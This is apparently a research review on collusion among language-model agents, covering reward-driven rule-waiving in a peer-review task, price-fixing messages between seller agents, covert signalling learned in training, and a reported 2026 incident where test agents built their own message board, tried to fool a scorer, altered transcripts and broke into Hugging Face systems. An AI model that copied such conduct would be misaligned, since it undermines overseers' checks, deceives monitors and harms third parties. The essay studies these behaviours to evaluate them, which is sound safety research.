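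An agent that hasn't seen the log can expect more reward from accepting its partner's work than from rejecting it. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If the partner's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it without seeing the log earns an expected 10*p* points and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). In Luo and colleagues' runs, *p* was about 0.87, so accepting was worth about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that rejects correct work then reads that it "reached the wrong verdict" and writes a private note about why it earned what it did.

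The agents' instructions are to maximise their reward while complying with the rule. The prompt doesn't mention a conspiracy, a rival or a monitor. The task is much milder than the July 2026 incident that Luo and colleagues mention as a parallel, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face.

Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log. Across ten models, 93.6% of runs had at least one such episode. Each run has ten episodes, and most models colluded in far more than one. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of its own problems than any other model, and colluded in 82% of episodes. Only Gemma completed more than one run in ten without colluding.

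Collusion never appeared in the first episode, so the opening prompt alone was not enough to cause it. It developed as agents followed the rule and read that they had been wrong. In one run, an agent wrote after a few episodes that "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. In the published runs of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, 98 of 100 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting 64% of the time after such a note and 11% of the time after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, these rates were 97% and 0%.

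The exact phrasing of the rule doesn't seem to matter much. When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B for six episodes, it colluded in 43% of them under the original wording and 52% under a paraphrase. They tried only one paraphrase, so another might have had a larger effect.

### Changing one thing after collusion has formed

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono used a version of this task with two rounds of messages to find out what keeps collusion going. Pairs of agents played until both had accepted without a log for the second time. Cahyono saved that history and resumed it several times with a different change each time, so every comparison is between continuations of the same history. The study used 15 histories from each of three models.

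The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. The last row comes from separate pairs that never received a reward or any feedback on their verdicts.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward and feedback stop without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward and feedback stop, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
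| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward and feedback stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents in the never-rewarded baseline pairs had a partner, a message channel and a rule that they could satisfy only by rejecting, yet they did not collude in any of 450 episodes. Reward or feedback was therefore necessary to start collusion, but the baseline can't show which mattered because these pairs lacked both.

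Once collusion had formed, it no longer depended on the reward. Agents that cared only about points would have had no reason to accept after the notice and a reason to stop under the penalty. With the penalty, accepting earns an average of 10*p* − 10, which is at most zero, and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*), which is at least zero. Four episodes may have been too few for the agents to understand the unexplained penalty, but DeepSeek and Gemini still colluded more than 80% of the time when a message told them exactly what they had done wrong.

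Simple repetition doesn't explain this persistence either. Cahyono took histories from before the first mutual acceptance, when most verdicts had been rejections, and changed the rule to allow a summary in place of the log. Of the next 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances, so the agents had not been rejecting out of habit.

The agents also responded when it became possible to follow the original rule. Cahyono announced that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faulty work in Bob's answers. Agents with a history of collusion accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, compared with none for agents whose memory had been wiped. This measures only how the agents treated the logs they received, so they might still have accepted a summary if a log had failed to arrive.

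Wiping the agents' memory had a lasting effect only when the reward was also removed. When the reward continued, pairs with no memory began to collude again, in 12%, 79% and 16% of the next five episodes for the three models. For GPT-6-Luna, losing only part of its memory could be enough to end collusion. In a small test with five histories and no reward, it stopped colluding when it could remember only its last two episodes. When it could remember five, it colluded at first, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of its memory.

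Cahyono measured the high collusion rates after the notice in pairs selected because they had already colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. The result also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, it colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after the notice, though this test had just five histories.

### Is an impossible rule a cue?

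Even if the prompt doesn't describe a plot, a rule that blocks all approval, combined with a reward for approving, could suggest what the experimenter expects. The feedback strengthens this suggestion, because an agent that obeys the rule reads that its verdict was "wrong", and the prompt has told it to use past episodes to improve. A model trained to follow instructions could reasonably infer that the experimenter wants it to accept. Awarding the points without calling the verdict "wrong" would help separate the incentive from the implied instruction.

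Research on impossible coding tasks suggests that a broken task can strongly affect how often models cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming problems whose tests contradicted the written specification, so models could pass only by cheating. On one set of problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On a harder set, letting it flag the task for a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9%, although the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. *CheatBench* (2026) notes that obviously impossible tasks can leave agents unsure what is expected of them. In its chess test, cheating fell sharply when the prompt no longer asked agents to beat the best chess programs.

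Newer models also follow instructions when they have an acceptable alternative to breaking them. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repair tasks with a test that no correct repair could pass, and told them not to edit the test. The models could ask for clarification, escalate to a person, refuse or stop. In 46 episodes with no further pressure, none of them edited the test.

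Alice and Bob could only accept or reject, but the prompt told them to reject if the evidence didn't meet the rule. Unlike the models in the coding experiments, which couldn't pass without cheating, they could complete every episode without breaking a rule, though this meant giving up some points.

Complying would still have made the review useless, because the agents would have rejected all the correct work along with the faulty work. A human reviewer might well decide that a good summary was enough, and some agents seem to have reasoned this way. After the notice that the reward had stopped, a DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It apparently thought that accepting followed the protocol. Cahyono accepts part of the objection, calling it a reasonable adaptation to start accepting summaries, and objects only that the agents continued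 after the reward stopped. Even that is less puzzling if they had settled on a new reading of the rule, since the notice gave them no new reason to doubt it.

However, the adaptation let faulty work through. In Luo and colleagues' runs of Qwen3.6-27B, about 13% of the work was faulty and 10.5% of verdicts accepted faulty work, so the model accepted roughly four-fifths of it. The model could also follow the stricter reading of the rule. When the researchers trained it with rewards for basing verdicts on evidence, collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, although its prompt, memory and feedback were the same. The trained model still received feedback that it was wrong after 86% of its rejections without a log. This shows that the feedback doesn't force an agent to accept work, but training one model on this task doesn't show how other models understood it.

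It would be useful to add a third verdict, "unable to verify", which could pass the case to a person and earn no points. Agents that were only trying to work within a broken procedure should choose it, while agents seeking the reward should keep accepting, which is worth 8.7 points on average.

### Two agents or a partnership

Alice and Bob may not be cooperating at all. Whatever its partner does, an agent earns more by accepting than by rejecting, so neither needs the other's help. Each could decide on its own to waive the rule, and the experiment would still count their verdicts as collusion.

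Replacing one of the agents suggests that this is often what happens. When Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped one partner's memory, the newcomer never accepted without a log. The remaining agent still did so in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that an untrained agent accepted without a log in 69% of its verdicts when paired with one of their trained agents, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent. The partner has some influence, because GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often with a newcomer than with their old partner.

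The agents weren't especially loyal or secretive either. In another exploratory test, Cahyono had an auditor ask GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner's log had arrived. The partner would lose 10 points if they truthfully said no. The agents had accepted the partner's work in 50 of the 60 verdicts, but they answered truthfully all 60 times. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, colluding agents accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

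A model that read the messages found an explicit agreement to accept in 5 of the 15 Gemini histories, 4 of the 15 DeepSeek histories and none of the GPT-6-Luna histories. In one, a Gemini agent wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". These pairs meet the working definition of collusion because they cooperated in breaking a rule and weakened the check that the operator wanted. Most of the other pairs look more like two reviewers who had separately stopped enforcing a rule.

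### Markets without a competitive default

Price fixing would avoid both problems, because a seller can follow the rules of a market and usually needs its rivals' help to keep prices high. Cahyono tried the save-and-resume method on two markets with GPT-6-Luna, but neither gave a usable result.

The method depends on knowing how agents behave without a shared history. In the review task, fresh agents reject, so any later acceptance must come from what happened in between. A market experiment needs a similar baseline in which fresh agents compete.

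The first pilot was a two-firm pricing game with the profit prompt described earlier. Prices settled in the range Cahyono counted as collusive in three of five markets and stayed above the monopoly price in the other two. New firms opened near the highest price they had been shown, which was also above the monopoly price. When Cahyono replaced one firm in the three collusive markets, prices rose above the collusive range in 21 of 30 periods. Collusion had therefore mostly ended by the study's measure, although customers were no better off.

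The second pilot used the metal market designed by Agrawal and colleagues, including the chief executive's message about margins. When Cahyono saved the five sessions, only one was trading clearly above the supposed competitive price of $90. All five then stayed at their last price for ten more rounds, whatever changed. Even sellers with no memory read the public record of trades and matched the prices in it.

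Cahyono points out that no seller in this market gains by undercutting. Each agent can trade one lot per round, so all five pairs of buyers and sellers can trade at any price between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. The $90 figure is only the midpoint of that range, and nothing in the market moves prices back to it.

Agrawal and colleagues compared ten sessions in which sellers could message each other with ten in which they couldn't. The prompt didn't suggest using the messages to collude, though the researchers expected capable models to take the channel itself as an "implicit nudge". Sellers who could message each other asked for higher prices, and a model rated their reasoning as more coordinated. But the average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Sellers with messages also earned less in total, about 451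 compared with 613, though these figures are very uncertain. The channel seems to have encouraged sellers to coordinate, but there is little sign that it helped them.

### Sellers with an optional chat

The messages themselves are more revealing in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*. It simulated a sealed-bid auction in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. The prompt gave each agent one goal, to maximise its total profit. It also described a WhatsApp-like messaging system, without saying what to use it for, and told agents they could stay silent.

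Sellers running on each of the 13 models tested tried to fix prices in the chat in at least some games. For example, a Grok 4 seller wrote to its rivals, "Suggest minimum of 25 USD to maximize profits. Agree?" Others proposed taking turns to win. Another model, o3, used the records to score each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

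That Grok 4 message is hard to read as anything but an attempt to fix prices, which nothing in the prompt had proposed. The percentages are less reliable, because they depend on the judgement of one model, which was also among those tested. They also measure what agents wrote, not how much prices rose. The study reports no comparable rates for games without the chat.

In some games, sellers could message buyers but not each other. The study gives examples, scored 9 or 10, in which a seller and a buyer agreed on a price in advance. Such a deal might shut out rivals, but it is also close to ordinary bargaining.

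The prompt also gave cues by telling each agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks. A model might take this to mean that it was not responsible for following the law. The prompt contained no rule against coordinating prices, and the study leaves open what effect adding one would have. The sellers in the auction therefore cooperated to break a norm that the prompt did not state, whereas the review task's prompt stated the rule clearly and a model could break it without cooperating.

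### Rewards during training

In the review task, the reward affected the agents through text that they could read and remember. Training can also reward collusion directly, by changing the model's weights. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied both routes, using one method that updated the weights and another that gave the model feedback to learn from in its context. They report that hidden messages between models can arise unintentionally when training rewards something other than what the designers want. Neither monitoring the models' outputs nor paraphrasing their messages fully prevented this.

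If a reward can produce covert signalling in this way, removing suggestive words from the prompt would not be enough to prevent it. But Mathew and colleagues designed both methods to bring the behaviour out reliably, so their result shows that it is possible, not how often ordinary training would cause it.

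## Whether the results carry over to real agent systems

An experiment can have one kind of validity without having another. Internal validity means that a comparison identifies a cause within the experiment. *Sticky Collusion* does well on this because every version continues from the same saved history. Construct validity means that a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. The experiment does less well on this because it counts two reviewers as colluding even when they stop enforcing a rule separately. External validity means that a finding holds for other models, tasks and settings.

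Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a test can measure a broad propensity only if its results generalise across situations and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). If a model colludes in one scaffold but not in another, the result describes how that model behaves in a particular scaffold rather than a general tendency to collude.

Someone who says that a collusion result carries over to real systems could be making any of these claims:

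- Real agents collude about as often as the experimental ones did.
- Whatever raised or lowered collusion in the experiment does the same in real systems.
- Agents of this kind can collude in a real system at all.

The claim about rates is the hardest to support. The overall rate in real use is

rate = Σ *wₖ* × *rₖ*,

where *wₖ* is the share of real episodes that involve situation *k*, and *rₖ* is the rate of collusion in that situation. An experiment estimates *r* for one situation, which researchers often choose because it is tempting. Only records of real use can supply *w*. If agents collude 40% of the time in a situation that makes up one in 10,000 real episodes, and never otherwise, the overall rate is 0.004%.

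A factor that causes collusion in an experiment can also cause it in real agent systems, even if the rate of collusion differs. For example, the word "secret" might double the odds of collusion both in a toy scenario and in a real pipeline where collusion is a hundred times rarer. A single well-documented case is enough to establish that collusion is possible.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

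The best-documented case happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

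OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed no other route and said that an agent that took one would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, let some run for days, and meant to isolate them from each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards off.

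Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Impossibility may not fully explain this, because hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to take part.

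The main message board began with an agent that had decided its task was impossible. It noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks, and they could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. They started several projects to fool the scorer, and these led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code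 repositories.

This fits the working definition of collusion because the agents cooperated in ways their operator had forbidden or tried to prevent, and they defeated the purpose of the test and harmed another company. No prompt had mentioned secrecy, a conspiracy or a private channel.

### Why newcomers joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI models label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. The models labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking a solution to their task or records of other attempts, 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or passwords, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels closely. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's investigators thought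 the agents were after the answers. Because the motives overlapped so much, both accounts could be partly right.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out, and *Deviant Machines* quotes one that refused because the attack was "clearly unethical". Refusals were rare, and over 90% of 533 agents already on the board before the attack joined it.

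Self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. They shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from the group's work without contributing.

Training may explain some of this, since it may have taught the agents to look for a channel even though the prompts didn't give them one. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its investigation found that, in rare cases, agents in training had improvised channels to reach each other, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The research model had also trained while an earlier unauthorised board existed.

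Unlike the agent that started the board, newcomers also found plans, requests and assignments waiting for them. Wijk and colleagues say the newcomers may have taken these for instructions. The messages supplied a goal, a method and co-workers, much as a role prompt does, except that other agents had written them. The first agent's decision to ask strangers for help is therefore better evidence of unprompted cooperation than the hundreds of decisions that followed it.

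### Whom the agents meant to deceive

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% managed it in small tests. When agents reasoned about doing this, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and the researchers found no case in which it was to fool a person. Agents also often discussed how to get past automated security checks.

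The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. In the clearest examples of this, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes at Hugging Face. None of them reported what was going on to humans either, though between three and six considered it.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It may have described deception too charitably, so finding few plots against humans is less reassuring.

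In the insider-trading study and many later experiments, the overseer represents someone with authority over the agents. If an experiment had tested only whether these agents would deceive such an overseer, they might have seemed fairly honest.

### Comparing the parts

The committee experiment by Mohsin and Rahman and the peer-review task in *Sticky Collusion* make a useful comparison because only one of their prompts describes a plot.

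| Part | Committee | Peer review | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Member with a secret brief | One of two reviewers | Solver of a security exercise |
| Goal | Steer a vote | Earn points for correct verdicts | Retrieve a flag by a route that might not exist |
| Channel | Private line from the researchers | Short messages between the partners | Board that the agents made themselves |
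| Monitor | Classifier with no effect on the discussion | None mentioned | Scorer that the agents imagined, and real security systems |
| Length | Four public rounds and a vote | Up to 13 episodes | Up to several days |
| Number of agents | Three to eight | Two | About 1,200 on the board |
| Stakes | Invented | Invented | A real company's systems and data |

The incident is most like the peer-review task in its goal. In both, the agents pursued a reward that the rules put out of reach, and they came to treat the rules as an obstacle. The incident differs most from the committee in its role and channel, the features that critics of toy scenarios most often call leading.

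The number of agents matters even if each one behaves exactly as it would in a small group. Suppose that an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, independently of the others. At least one of *n* agents then does so with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is 0.04% for a group of four and 86% for 20,000 agents. A laboratory could run the small group a thousand times and probably never see it happen. Once a board exists, everyone else can find it, so a very rare act by one agent can change what hundreds of others do.

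The length of the run and the number of agents also allowed a division of labour that a four-round discussion is too short for. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

The agents seem to have held back only occasionally because of the stakes. One agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied, but the attack on Hugging Face continued.

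Some experiments fall between a toy problem and a working system. Nakamura and colleagues modelled their environments on workflows in hospitals, software development and logistics, while Zeng and Rudzicz used two games, *Liar's Bar* and *Cleanup*. Basing a scenario on a real workplace makes it more like real work, but the harm in it is still invented.

### What the incident can settle

The incident shows that current models can collude on a large scale, and harm a real company, without a prompt that suggests it. It also weakens the artefact argument's third premise, that cues written by the experimenter cause the collusion. The agents did think they were being tested, but they thought it was a test of skill, and its instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. Agents trying to confirm what the experimenter expected would have followed those instructions.

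However, the incident doesn't establish how often agents in ordinary use would join such an attack. About 700 agents took part, and the rate depends on which agents are counted. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board before the attack joined the attack, as did about 58% of the 1,200 that ever used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them took part. The agents also influenced each other, so statistically the incident is closer to one observation than to 700.

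The conditions were also unusual. The agents knew they would be scored, worked without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and mostly ran on an unreleased model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, using the production version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its usual system prompt could cut the rate of break-ins to less than 1% of the rate under a generic research prompt.

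The hundredfold drop in break-ins is the best available evidence against carrying the rate over to real systems, and it shows clearly that the result did not generalise across scaffolds. The software and the system prompt changed together, and the new prompt encourages models to stay within bounds, so the test doesn't show which change made the difference. It also measured break-ins, not cooperation between agents. Even the reduced rate could be a problem: if half of all runs under the research prompt involved a break-in, 1% of that rate would be 500 break-ins per 100,000 runs.

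### Reproducing the first step

Since the incident, researchers have rebuilt parts of it under controlled conditions. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) told agents in the system prompt that they had been trained to collaborate effectively with others when this helped with a task. With this line added, the agents asked other agents for help much more often. The paper describes this as possible "crude evidence" that real training in collaboration could increase unwanted coordination. However, the agents may simply have taken the line as an invitation to collaborate. They also frequently considered that they might be in an evaluation or a synthetic task.

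*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested the decision that started the incident by giving half of its agents tasks they couldn't finish. A single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to begin coordinating on it, and a rule against using it didn't stop them. The difference from a control condition is unlikely to be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.0003). These agents knew from the configuration that a board existed, though nobody had assigned it to them, whereas the agents at OpenAI had to discover that they could make one.

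*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store intermediate results. Two of the agents each had half of the same calculation and couldn't finish it alone. The prompts never mentioned other agents, or that all four shared the store.

In all 50 runs of the original version, at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read a value that another had written to the store. When the researchers deleted the words "check your workspace again before submitting", this happened in 1 of 50 runs. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written description without seeing the original code, got the same two results. When each agent had a separate store, the pair never solved their problem.

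This wasn't collusion, because the agents broke no rule and harmed nobody, and they may not have realised that anyone else was there. But an ablation can remove nearly all of a behaviour without showing that demand characteristics caused it. Here, the deleted words made the agents look at the store a second time, after their partner had written to it, but didn't hint at cooperation or at what the researchers expected.

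The rates also depended on the model and the wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro never read another agent's value, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 45 of 49 runs. When the second researcher wrote new prompts to the same specification, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 50 of 50 runs to 41, and the agents reached the right answer in 13 runs, down from 48. Abrahamsson and colleagues attribute part of the overall drop across models to differences in the software. If results vary this much in an arithmetic exercise, a collusion rate from one scenario is unlikely to hold exactly in a company's pipeline.

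### Agents on a public wiki

As well as Hugging Face, agents affected a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. They wrote thousands of pages into it between May and July 2026, during another OpenAI evaluation, which set timed research questions. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs about 900 groups of agents from the wiki's records. It also cites a case at the UK AI Security Institute in which agents turned a code repository into a message board. Agents have therefore improvised communication channels in more than one test, but all these cases come from evaluations rather than ordinary use.

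In the wiki records, Lütje found no robust link between agents' coordination and their progress on the questions. But the records contain only what the agents wrote, without their prompts or the correct answers, so researchers can't tell from them what started the coordination or whether it helped.

Some new agents adopted a marker that other agents were putting on their pages. Of these, 40.2% had requested pages with the marker beforehand, compared with 31.7% of new agents that didn't adopt it. Lütje first interpreted this as agents learning the marker from each other, but withdrew the claim because agents that chose similar pages could produce the same pattern.

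Real data avoid the artificiality of an invented scenario, but they can still mislead. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes four ways to mistakenly find coordination in the same records. The researchers noticed one of their own errors only because an observed count exactly equalled the total number of candidate pairs.

### What a bridging study would need

A study could link the two kinds of evidence by varying the same cue in a toy scenario and in a realistic pipeline, using the same model and definition of collusion. For example, it could label a channel "private" or "team" in both. If changing the label raised the odds of collusion by a similar factor in each, its effect would carry over even if the rates of collusion were very different. If the label mattered only in the toy scenario, that would support the argument that the cue's effect is an artefact.

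The realistic half needs tasks and records from a working pipeline, including the system prompts, the messages, who read each message, and whether the work was correct. Researchers could then rerun those tasks in simulation and check what made the agents suspicious, as in the three-way comparison described earlier.

Such a study would need many episodes if collusion is rare. Suppose the cue doubles the odds of collusion. If the toy scenario's collusion rate is 30% without the cue, about 140 episodes per version give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. If the pipeline's rate without the cue is 0.3%, the same test needs about 7,900 episodes per version. Researchers could run fewer episodes by oversampling the situations in which collusion is most likely, but they would then need the records to estimate how common those situations are.

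*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to test whether simulating a model's deployment can predict how often it will misbehave after release. Researchers outside OpenAI don't have such data, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine whether public conversations could be used instead. Neither kind of data is a good substitute for the messages agents in a pipeline send each other.

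Keppo and colleagues call field validation essential once language-model pricing systems produce observable data. Market prices could provide that data, and outsiders can collect them more easily than private messages. But prices alone wouldn't reveal the agents' prompts, so researchers would still need firms to share the prompts or vary them.

No 2026 study appears to have varied the same cue in both a toy collusion scenario and a working pipeline. The reproductions of the Hugging Face incident come closest, because they start from a real case and change one element at a time. However, their results can't be compared with the same change in the original evaluation, because OpenAI never ran it both with and without the line about collaboration.
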